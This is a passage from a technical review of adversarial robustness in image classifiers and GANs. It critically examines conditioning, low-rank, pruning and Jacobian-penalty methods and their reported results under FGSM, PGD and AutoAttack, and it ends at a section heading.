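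Mixup's objective seems a more likely cause than gradient masking in the usual sense, because FGSM follows the gradient of the ordinary loss and succeeds. The objective sums the cross-entropy loss over five copies of the image, with all values divided by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 respectively. It also pulls the network's response towards that of another, "virtual" image, and in the setting used here the cross-entropy part has a weight of only 0.001. Gradients of this objective may be a poor guide to misclassifying the original image, and apparently a worse one for the penalized network than for the ordinary one.

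Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that the shrunken copies explain the result. In their view, a low κ limits how fast the loss can grow relative to the size of the input, which may protect against an attack that exploits changes of scale. They don't test this idea, but it would be easy to do so by dropping the shrunken copies from the attack or by running PGD at the same budget. Whatever the explanation, resistance to one attack's choice of objective is of little use when a simpler attack succeeds.

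The same comparison shows that FGSM can overstate robustness. The full-size transformer on UCM loses only 3.3 points as the FGSM budget grows from 0.05 to 0.3. But Mixup at 0.1 lowers its accuracy to 51.05%, so its true accuracy at 0.3 is no higher than that, and the FGSM figure of 89.71% is the result of a weak attack. The penalized transformer trails it by 4.7 points under Mixup at 0.1, compared with 20 under FGSM. For the full-size VGG16 on UCM, Mixup at 0.1 likewise lowers the upper bound on accuracy at 0.3 from 54.96% to 37.25%. Neither attack is reliable across all the networks, so a tester would at least have to count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both.

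### Multi-step attacks

Jitter, the third attack, also takes five steps. It adds random noise to the network's normalized output before computing the loss, to keep the attack from settling too early on one direction. The penalty helps against Jitter in every case, and recovers about 70% of the accuracy that VGG16 on UCM lost to compression. But the largest budget is 0.045, and each step is as long as the budget, so Jitter as configured here cannot refine a perturbation in small steps as PGD does.

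An appendix to the latest version of the paper includes a PGD test of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. At the largest budget, 0.3, accuracy was 29.9% for the full-size network, 15.0% for DLRT and 16.6% for RobustDLRT. Compression halved robust accuracy, and the penalty recovered 1.6 of the 14.9 points lost, or 11%. Under FGSM at 0.3, it recovered 4.0 of 6.2 points, or 65%. The two budgets may not be on the same scale, so the absolute figures are hard to compare, but the penalty recovered a much smaller share of the loss under PGD, the more thorough attack. Schotthöfer and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

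This result should count more than any other RobustDLRT result in judging whether conditioning makes compressed networks robust. It is consistent with a small benefit, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that the method matches or surpasses full-size networks under strong attacks.

### Comparison with CondLR

Schotthöfer and colleagues also compare RobustDLRT with other methods on CIFAR-10 under the standard sign-based FGSM. At a budget of 0.006, RobustDLRT reaches 54.15% accuracy with 94% of the parameters removed. They list CondLR at 50.17% with half the parameters removed and 36.66% with 80% removed, and conclude that their method beats every alternative.

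Schotthöfer and colleagues trained only the first three networks in this comparison (the full-size one, DLRT and RobustDLRT) and copied the other rows from Savostianova and colleagues. The RobustDLRT networks start from ImageNet weights and train on randomly mirrored images, while Savostianova and colleagues did not use mirroring. This difference in training shows in the accuracy of the ordinary full-size VGG16 at 0.006, which is 53.71% for Schotthöfer's network and 45.92% for Savostianova's, which the comparison leaves out. Measured against its own full-size network, RobustDLRT gained 0.4 points and CondLR at 50% compression gained 4.3.

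At high compression, the comparison does favour RobustDLRT. CondLR with 80% of the parameters removed fell at least 5 points below its own full-size network at this budget, while RobustDLRT lost nothing with 94% removed. Part of this advantage comes from DLRT and the pretrained starting point, since DLRT without the penalty scored 47.56%, also well above CondLR with 80% removed. The comparison includes CondLR only with the loosest tolerance, τ = 0.5. With τ = 0.1, CondLR scored 40.13% with 80% removed.

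### Black-box attacks and adversarial training

In a separate experiment, Schotthöfer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and training data but not that the network is compressed. They computed FGSM perturbations on the full-size VGG16 and applied them to the compressed networks. At a budget of 1.0, far larger than in the earlier tests, accuracy on UCM was 76.00% with DLRT and 84.76% with RobustDLRT. The full-size network's accuracy was 33.23%, but this can't serve as a baseline for the other two because the perturbations were computed from its own gradients, and perturbations are usually less effective on other networks. A fair control would be a second full-size network, trained separately and attacked with the same perturbed images.

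Park and two of the three earlier researchers, Schotthöfer and Schnake, found in *Exploring Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Low-rank Constrained Neural Networks* that low-rank training is not a sufficient defence against black-box attacks and sometimes does worse than a full-size network. This overturns the more hopeful reading of the earlier experiment, that compression alone is effective protection. They did find that controlling the spectrum during training improves robustness to black-box attacks, much as it does when the attacker can see the weights.

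The penalty also combines well with adversarial training. Schotthöfer and colleagues trained VGG16 on UCM with half of each batch attacked by FGSM, and averaged the results over five runs. At an attack budget of 1.0, the full-size network reached 89.91% accuracy, RobustDLRT 89.42% and DLRT 82.96%, so the penalty recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to compression. All three had about 92.5% clean accuracy. Adversarial training itself had a much larger effect, raising the full-size network's accuracy at a budget of 0.5 from 45.14% to 91.90%. Because the networks were trained and tested on the same one-step attack, they may have suffered the collapse that one-step adversarial training is known for, and a PGD test would be needed to rule this out.

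### A later use in cyber defence

*Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games between advanced persistent threats* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the penalty outside image classification. It models a power grid under a long, stealthy intrusion. The attacker manipulates a few entry points, and the defender keeps reconfiguring parts of the system to make the attacker's knowledge obsolete. A network with one hidden layer estimates how well the defender can expect to do from any state of the grid, and these estimates determine the defence strategy. Tian and colleagues train this network with essentially the four-part step described above, including R(S). At rank 5, with 1,000 voltages as input, this removed about 94% of the parameters and worsened the defender's result by 2.3%.

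Here the penalty is used to protect against tampering with the network's weights rather than its input. Tian and colleagues prove that if an attacker changes the core S by a small amount, the defender's loss is at most a constant times κ(S) times the size of the change. They assume that U, V and the attacker's strategy stay fixed. Raising β from 0 to 1 lowered κ from 83.7 to 31.0, and the measured sensitivity also fell.

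Across networks, though, κ was a poor predictor of sensitivity. Tian and colleagues trained eight networks of different ranks with β = 0.1, altered each core at random and measured how much its estimates changed. κ ranged from 47 to 1,583, so using the same β did not hold it to any particular level. Sensitivity ranged only from 0.09 to 0.51, and κ accounted for just 17% of that variation. Tian and colleagues therefore treat their bound as a worst-case guarantee, not a prediction.

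## TSCNC: conditioning in heavily pruned networks

CondLR and RobustDLRT compress a layer by storing it as thin factors. Pruning instead keeps the layer's shape and sets most of its weights to zero. The share of zeros is the layer's sparsity. Feng and colleagues argue that extreme sparsity makes a layer ill-conditioned, and they designed TSCNC (a transformed sparse constraint joined with a condition number constraint) to prevent this. They evaluated it with AutoAttack, a stronger test than Singh, Savostianova, Schotthöfer and their respective colleagues used.

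### How pruning changes κ

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has two singular values of 1.41, so κ = 1. Setting the −1 to zero changes the singular values to 1.62 and 0.62, and κ rises to 2.62. Setting the rest of that row to zero makes one singular value 0, so κ is infinite under Feng and colleagues' definition.

Near-empty rows have a similar effect in larger matrices. If a matrix has no more rows than columns, its smallest singular value is at most the length of its shortest row, and its largest is at least the length of its longest row, so κ is at least the longest length divided by the shortest. In a 512 × 512 layer with 99% of its weights removed at random, a row keeps about five weights on average, and about three of the 512 rows lose all of theirs. In small layers, this happens at lower pruning rates. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, so random pruning at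 95% would remove every weight from a quarter of such filters.

However, a sparse matrix can have a low κ. The 512 × 512 identity matrix is 99.8% zeros and has κ = 1. The condition number depends on which weights remain after pruning and how large they are.

A high κ from a near-empty row is also weak evidence of fragility. The matrix diag(1, 1, 0.001) has κ = 1,000 because its third output is almost always close to zero. Deleting that output lowers κ to 1 but barely changes the network, unless the next layer gives it unusually large weight. An empty row is an accidental form of what *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) calls structured pruning, in which engineers deliberately remove whole filters.

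### Moderate and extreme sparsity

Feng and colleagues attribute the benefit of moderate pruning to a lower Lipschitz constant and the harm of extreme pruning to κ, which they say then becomes the dominant influence.

The first half of this account draws on *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which proves that when weights are removed at random, an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant falls as sparsity grows. The guaranteed reduction is negligible in any network that still works, because the proof relies on the chance that pruning switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer, after which the scores no longer depend on the input. One of the paper's MNIST networks has 100 neurons in that layer, with 300 inputs each. If 90% of the weights are removed at random, a given neuron has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of losing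 all its inputs, and all 100 would have to be switched off.

Their experiments provide better support. They repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. Robustness rose up to a certain sparsity and then fell. They also tested two very sparse MNIST networks from an earlier pruning paper co-written by two of the same researchers. They attacked these networks with FGSM, at a budget of 0.1, and with DeepFool, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the class.

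| Network | Sparsity | FGSM accuracy | Mean DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse fully connected network was more robust under one attack and less robust under the other. Guo and colleagues attribute the eventual decline to lost capacity and do not mention κ.

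The argument that rising κ makes heavily pruned networks less robust comes from *Learning Extremely Lightweight and Robust Model with Differentiable Constraints*, an earlier paper by Wei, Xu and colleagues. Its first author also worked on TSCNC. They pruned a VGG16 network and plotted κ and robust accuracy against the share of weights removed. Beyond about 90%, κ climbed steeply and robust accuracy dropped, but the plot fits the capacity explanation equally well.

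### A theorem that cannot show κ dominates

Feng and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two quantities:

L / (2σmax) ≤ κ(W)

Here L is a local Lipschitz constant and σmax is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W. The inequality holds for every matrix, however well or badly conditioned, because the left-hand side is at most 1 and κ is at least 1. The bound on the left-hand side follows from L ≤ 2σmax, which holds because a perturbation δ changes each score of a linear layer by at most σmax‖δ‖, and so changes the difference between two scores by at most 2σmax‖δ‖.

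The theorem therefore places no limit on L beyond the one already set by the spectral norm. Rearranged, it gives L ≤ 2σmaxκ, which is weaker than L ≤ 2σmax unless κ = 1. For the matrix diag(3, 2, 1), the difference between the first two scores has L = √13, or about 3.6, so L/(2σmax) is about 0.6. Changing the last entry to 0.001 raises κ from 3 to 3,000 but leaves L and σmax unchanged. The theorem does not show that κ is the dominant factor at high sparsity.

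### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero, but a small weight can have a large effect on the loss. A standard estimate is that removing a weight w raises the loss by about ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Removing a weight of 0.1 with h = 100 raises the loss by about 0.5, while removing a weight of 0.5 with h = 1 raises it by only about 0.125, so the larger weight should be removed first.

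TSCNC's pruning step builds on a version of this idea from Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, or MAD for short. Their procedure starts from an adversarially trained network:

1. Attack a training image with PGD.
2. Give every weight a multiplier between 0 and 1, and adjust the multipliers for 20 steps so that the network classifies the attacked image correctly.
3. Use the curvature of the adversarial loss to estimate how much each weight's suppressed part matters, taking some interactions between weights into account.
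4. Average these estimates over the training images and remove the weights with the lowest values.
5. Train the remaining weights adversarially.

The ranking helps identify which weights matter for robustness. Lee and colleagues removed 90% of a VGG16 network's weights and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 45.1% when they removed the lowest-ranked weights first, 39.7% when they removed weights at random, and 38.7% when they removed the highest-ranked first. The weights of the first few layers had the highest values, so removing the lowest-ranked weights first tends to spare the small early filters that random pruning would leave with no weights.

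The other main competing method is *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which gives each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself, and trains the scores on the adversarial loss. Each prediction uses only the highest-scoring weights, but every score is updated, so a weight that drops out can return. *HYDRA* then permanently removes the lowest-scoring weights and retrains the rest.

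TSCNC differs from both chiefly in the last stage, where it adds its constraint to the adversarial loss.

### Results under AutoAttack

Feng and colleagues compare TSCNC with HYDRA and MAD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. They report that their constraints make heavily pruned networks significantly more robust. The most informative result is an ablation on a wide residual network with 95% of its weights removed, where training with the constraint raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.6% to 53.5%.

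A gain of 7.9 points under this attack is hard to attribute to gradient masking, and it is surprisingly large. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, an unpruned wide residual network reached 52.7% with standard adversarial training and 53.9% with the best of three training methods.

The PGD figures are less reliable. The text of the TSCNC paper reports that accuracy under PGD rises from 68.7% to 72.8%, but the table lists 57.6% instead of 72.8%. The table's figure is more believable because it is about 4 points above the accuracy under AutoAttack, and Lee and colleagues found gaps of 2.4 to 5.1 points for their wide networks on CIFAR-10. A figure of 72.8% would leave a gap of 19 points.

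How far TSCNC leads other methods depends on whose figures are used for them. For wide residual networks at 90% sparsity, Feng and colleagues list 49.5% for MAD and 49.2% for HYDRA, while Lee and colleagues had reported 51.5% and 50.8%. TSCNC reaches 53.5% at 95% sparsity, with half as many weights, so it leads on both sets of figures, but its lead over MAD is 4 points on the first and 2 on the second. On Tiny-ImageNet, any lead is over a low baseline, since Lee and colleagues' best network at 90% sparsity withstood AutoAttack on only 17.2% of images.

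Piras and colleagues retested ten methods for pruning individual weights under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They did not test TSCNC, but their results show how strong its baselines should have been. HARP, from *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024), learns a separate sparsity for each layer. FlyingBird prunes during training and lets removed weights grow back. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

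| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 43.81% | 42.61% | 35.56% |
| MAD | 39.80% | 38.10% | 25.90% |
| HARP | 42.83% | 41.21% | 42.02% |
| FlyingBird | 43.95% | 44.47% | 40.49% |
| Smallest weights removed | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| Smallest weights, sparsity set layer by layer | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

MAD does much worse here than in its own paper. Piras and colleagues fell about 5 points short of MAD's published CIFAR-10 results and invited its creators to supply their networks. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* also reports failing to reproduce MAD fully. HYDRA's original figure for VGG16 at 95% was 48.7%, but Sehwag and colleagues measured it with PGD and trained on additional images. Such differences between laboratories are as large as TSCNC's lead over its rivals, though they do not affect the ablation.

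HARP fits least well with the claim that κ dominates at extreme sparsity. Removing 99% of the weights lowered its accuracy by only 3 points, from 45.09% for the full network, even though HARP has no term aimed at κ. Choosing the sparsity of each layer may happen to prevent near-empty rows, but it also protects the capacity of small layers. Piras and colleagues credit the flexibility of this choice for the gains and did not measure κ.

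### The constraint leaves κ unchanged

Feng and colleagues' condition number constraint penalises the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm, log ‖W‖F². Its gradient is

2W / ‖W‖F²

The gradient of the penalty is the weight matrix multiplied by a positive number. A gradient step on the penalty therefore shrinks all the weights, and so all the singular values, by the same factor, which leaves the condition number κ unchanged.

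For singular values 3, 2 and 1, ‖W‖F² is 14 and the gradient is W/7. A step of size 0.7 multiplies W by 0.9, giving singular values 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. The ratio of largest to smallest, κ, stays at 3 however many such steps follow. By contrast, a single step of size 0.1 on Schotthöfer and colleagues' penalty R(S) lowered κ from 3 to 2.26. The same reasoning applies to a pruned matrix, because its zeros remain zero when multiplied by 0.9.

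The penalty limits the largest singular value, which cannot exceed the Frobenius norm. But κ depends equally on the smallest singular value, which the penalty shrinks just as fast.

In training, the classification loss acts on the weights at the same time, so κ may still change, though it is not obvious whether it will rise or fall. The loss can rebuild the directions useful for classification while the others keep shrinking, which would raise κ. Weight decay also has a gradient proportional to W, and in Nenov and colleagues' experiment it raised κ from 43 to more than 4,000.

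Wei and colleagues' earlier method had a second term that treats singular values unequally. It penalises the squared logarithm of a quantity based on the determinant of WᵀW, which is the product of the squared singular values when W has at least as many rows as columns. The term raises every non-zero singular value when this product is very small and lowers them when it is large, changing the smallest the most in both cases. For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, it would therefore make κ worse. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining this term with a Frobenius penalty. TSCNC keeps a Frobenius penalty but omits the determinant term.

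That earlier method outperformed HYDRA under AutoAttack, with 20.8% accuracy compared with 17.7% on CIFAR-100, using a VGG16 network compressed a hundredfold. But it also builds each large matrix from two small ones, so the gain may not come from conditioning.

### A simpler explanation for the gain

TSCNC's penalty, summed over the layers, is the logarithm of the product of their squared Frobenius norms. For reasons unrelated to κ, Liu, Cui and Chan had already proposed this quantity in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), which Feng and colleagues cite. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. In a ReLU network without biases, training can reduce that sum without changing the output, by scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor. This rescaling leaves the product of the norms unchanged. The product also gives an upper bound,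 up to a constant, on how fast the scores can change with the input, so penalising it is a way to limit the Lipschitz constant.

Liu and colleagues tested their penalty on unpruned networks, where near-empty rows are not the problem. The table shows their results for an adversarially trained wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The Parseval row gives results for the orthogonality update of Cisse and colleagues without the weighted averages.

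| Penalty | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 89.44% | 72.56% | 41.01% |
| Parseval orthogonality | 89.39% | 73.13% | 36.84% |
| Liu and colleagues' penalty | 89.90% | 73.51% | 44.15% |

At the larger budget, close to the usual 8/255, the norm penalty gained 3.1 points over weight decay, while the method that does push singular values together lost 4.2. The penalty also has a part that encourages sparsity, so the gain may not come entirely from penalizing the norms. Without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD at 0.01 was lower with the penalty (16.71%) than with weight decay (21.25%).

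The TSCNC ablation is good evidence that penalising the norms makes a heavily pruned network more robust, but it does not isolate the effect of conditioning. To isolate that effect, Feng and colleagues would have to compare their constraint with one that lowers κ at a fixed Frobenius norm, and report the singular values of both networks after training.

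## Penalties on the sensitivity of the whole network

The methods so far act on one weight matrix at a time, but an attacker changes the input and cares only about the final output. Some researchers therefore penalise the sensitivity of the whole network. This avoids the product bound and its problems with null spaces and biases, but training has to measure the sensitivity separately at each image.

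### The Jacobian and relative sensitivity

The Jacobian J(x) of a network f is the matrix of output changes per unit of input change. Each row belongs to one score and lists how fast that score changes with each input value. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

so the output moves by at most about ‖J(x)‖ · ‖δ‖, where ‖J(x)‖ is the spectral norm. The network's relative sensitivity at x is

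‖J(x)‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

For differentiable networks, this is the local condition number that Savostianova and colleagues define as a limit. Beerens and Higham computed it in this form in *Adversarial Ink*. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) traces the Jacobian's role in measuring sensitivity back to Rice's work in 1966.

The product of the layers' condition numbers can be much larger than this quantity. For example, suppose a two-layer network has W₁ = diag(10, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 5), with a ReLU between them and no biases. When both input entries are positive, the ReLU changes nothing and J = W₂W₁ = diag(10, 5). At (1, 1) the output is (10, 5), and the relative sensitivity is 10 · 1.41/11.2, or about 1.3. It stays below 2 for all positive inputs, but the layers' condition numbers, κ = 10 and κ = 5, multiply to 50.

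Changing W₂ to diag(5, 1) does not change either layer's condition number, but J becomes diag(50, 1) and the relative sensitivity approaches 50 for inputs close to (0, 1). A penalty on each layer's κ is therefore the same for both networks, although the second network's sensitivity on these inputs can approach 25 times the first's maximum. The product of the layers' condition numbers is accurate only when successive layers stretch the same directions most. Johnson and Rim, in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, observe that this alignment generally does not occur, so limits on every layer restrict a network more than robustness requires.

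### Penalising the Jacobian

According to *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019), Gu and Rigazio proposed a Jacobian penalty against adversarial attacks in 2014. They thought the full matrix would take too much computation, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian instead. Later researchers found that this reduced clean accuracy for little gain in robustness. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) penalised the full Jacobian in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, and Hoffman and colleagues reduced the computation enough to use this penalty on large networks.

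Their penalty is (λ/2) ‖J(x)‖F², averaged over the images in a batch. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries of J. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes per image on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimate it with a single pass:

1. Draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C classes.
2. Combine the scores into one number, v · f(x).
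3. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the input, which equals Jᵀv.
4. Square the gradient's length and multiply by C.

The factor C is needed because a random unit vector has, on average, only 1/C of its squared length along any one axis. For the toy classifier A, with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal, the true value is 14. Drawing v = (1, 0, 0) gives 27 and v = (0, 0, 1) gives 3, but the average over all directions is exactly 14.

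A single estimate is therefore very noisy. Hoffman and colleagues prove that its variance, relative to the square of the true value, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes, this allows a standard deviation of up to 122% of the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobians reduces this to about 12%. On MNIST, training with one random vector per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty. This training took 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had already used the same estimate in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), but to improve accuracy on clean images.

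The penalty reduces absolute sensitivity but does not specifically target κ. Training can partly satisfy it, as it can a limit on the Lipschitz constant, by shrinking the scores, which changes no decision. The cross-entropy loss works against this shrinking because it rewards large differences between scores.

The table gives clean accuracy and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on test images. Dropout switches off random neurons during training.

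| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, norm | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty reduced the norm by a factor of thirty without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, and the network with all three methods was 2.1 points less accurate than the one with dropout alone.

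### Results under attack

Hoffman and colleagues tested their networks with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the class. On MNIST, networks with the Jacobian penalty withstood both attacks better than adversarially trained ones. But the adversarial training used FGSM with very small budgets, drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, whereas Singh and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 on the same dataset.

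On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but results under PGD were mixed when Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some ResNet-18 images no matter how large a perturbation was allowed. Hoffman and colleagues say they had not tuned the attack carefully, so the ResNet-18 results may overstate robustness. On ImageNet, a single run per setting showed gains against both attacks but none against random noise.

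A later comparison found much smaller benefits. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with several Jacobian penalties. The Frobenius penalty raised accuracy under a two-step PGD attack from 11.7% to 13.3% but lowered it under FGSM from 24.4% to 23.5%. Their own penalty, which acts on whichever input value influences the scores most, reached 14.5% under PGD. All of these figures probably overstate the network's robustness, because PGD with only two steps is a weak attack.

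### The loss gradient and smooth activations

An attacker who follows the gradient uses only one combination of the Jacobian's rows:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of this gradient. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalise that sum on clean images. They fine-tuned a vision transformer with 100 passes over ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack.

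| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time, without attacking any training images. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because the evaluation used AutoAttack and the network's accuracy under PGD falls towards zero as the perturbation budget grows. This is far stronger evidence of robustness than any conditioning penalty has produced without adversarial training, and the method has no term for κ. However, clean accuracy dropped by 6.4 points, almost as much as with adversarial training.

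The penalty's success depended heavily on the activation function. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 16.94% clean accuracy and 6.82% under AutoAttack with ReLU, but 60.34% and 30.00% with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Adversarial training worked about equally well with both. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on that gradient. This may also help explain why Hoffman and colleagues had more consistent results on MNIST, where their network used the smooth tanh, than on CIFAR-10, where it used ReLU.

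In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) estimated the gradient penalty from small differences in the loss and trained ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They considered the method competitive with adversarial training, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues write that no earlier gradient penalty was competitive on ImageNet.

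### Low-rank Householder expansions

All these penalties differentiate the network with respect to its input. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim showed that, for small perturbations, a forward pass can supply similar information. Their method starts from the fact that |z|, the vector of absolute values of z, has the same length as z, so a mirror reflection can turn one into the other. Numerical analysts call this a Householder reflection. ReLU(z) lies halfway between z and |z|, which gives

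ReLU(z) = z − (v · z) v

where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. For z = (2, −3, −4), v is (0, −0.6, −0.8) and v · z is 5. Subtracting 5v from z leaves (2, 0, 0), as ReLU should.

For two layers without biases, substituting this into the network gives

f(x) = W₂W₁x − ((W₁ᵀv) · x) W₂v

Without its activation, the network would compute W₂W₁x. The rest of the formula changes only when the input changes along W₁ᵀv, and it moves the scores only along W₂v. In a network with L layers, the activations contribute at most L − 1 independent input directions and at most L − 1 independent score directions. Johnson and Rim use these directions as an estimate of where the whole network is most sensitive.

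The estimate is approximate because v changes with the input. In the example, adding a small multiple of (0, 0.8, −0.6) to z has no effect on the ReLU's output, but the formula, which holds v fixed, passes the change on in full. The estimate was still informative on a small convolutional MNIST network, which AutoAttack fooled on 28.01% of images. That share fell to 9.20% when Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven estimated input directions, but only to 25.42% when they used seven random directions instead.

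Training uses the output directions. For each hidden layer, the method takes the change made by the ReLU and passes it through the remaining layers without their activations. It adds a random multiple of the result to the scores, then penalises the network if the shifted scores no longer give its original prediction. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with relative ℓ2 budgets, so a budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm up to 10% of the image's.

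| Relative ℓ2 budget | Ordinary | Householder method | PGD training, 3 steps | PGD training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.1 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The method matches adversarial training at budgets up to 0.02, which Johnson and Rim regard as their main result. However, the ordinary network is also within 0.4 points of the others at 0.02, so results in this range barely distinguish the methods. Larger budgets are more informative. At 0.1, the method gains 17 points over ordinary training, about three quarters of the gain from 40-step adversarial training. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it reaches 70.05%, compared with 25.00% for the ordinary network and 88.67% for 40-step training. Attacks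 computed on other networks did less damage than direct ones, which is also evidence against gradient masking.

A pass over the data took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step adversarial training. The clean accuracy in the table took considerable tuning. With standard fixed settings, it was 1–2 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, or roughly three to five times as many errors on MNIST. Johnson and Rim recovered the loss by randomising the size of the shift, rescaling the penalty at every step and choosing whichever of 25 random starts did best on validation images. They tested only on MNIST, where almost any network exceeds 99% accuracy, so the loss of accuracy on harder data is unknown.

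### Jacobian clamping

Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, tested whether the conditioning of the Jacobian matters in its own right, which experiments with the penalties above do not test. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random vectors into images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's Jacobian J describes how the image changes with the random vector. They measured the condition number of JᵀJ, which is the square of the κ of J.

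In ten MNIST runs that differed only in their random starting weights, the four generators with the lowest condition numbers also had the four best scores on two measures of image quality. Badly conditioned generators often left out a digit entirely. Since a third factor could have caused both problems, Odena and colleagues intervened. For each random vector z they added a random change of length 1 to get z′, and computed

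Q = ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ / ‖z − z′‖

where G is the generator. They then penalised any Q below 1 or above 20. If every singular value of J lay in that range, κ could not exceed 20.

The penalty lowered the condition numbers and improved average image quality on three datasets, with ten runs each. The best runs were no better than before, but far fewer runs failed. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten clamped runs did well, and in the other the penalty did not keep Q within its limits. These results support a causal role for the Jacobian's singular values, but less clearly for κ, because a random change mixes all directions, so a single tiny singular value hardly affects Q, and because the upper limit on Q also restricts absolute sensitivity.

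Good conditioning was not sufficient either. Odena and colleagues trained a generator without an adversary to memorise 10,000 digits, half of them copies of the same 4. This generator was better conditioned than the successful GANs but produced mostly fours. They suggest the link may be specific to how GANs train.

Odena and colleagues measured image quality in all these experiments and did not test adversarial robustness. Their result also may not carry over to classifiers. A lower limit on sensitivity makes sense for a generator, which should produce a different image for every change to its random vector. The same limit would force a classifier to respond to random noise, even though it should ignore most changes to its input.

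## The weight spectra of adversarially trained networks

Every method so far changes the weights or the Jacobian and then measures robustness. One can instead make a network robust with adversarial training and then examine its weights. Adversarial training targets robustness directly without constraining the weights, so if well-conditioned layers are an important source of robustness, it should tend to produce them. The small networks of Singh and colleagues do not fit this prediction, since adversarial training raised their highest κ in all four cases. Later studies used larger networks and stronger attacks, but most measured the size of the weights, not their conditioning.

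### Penalties on layer norms

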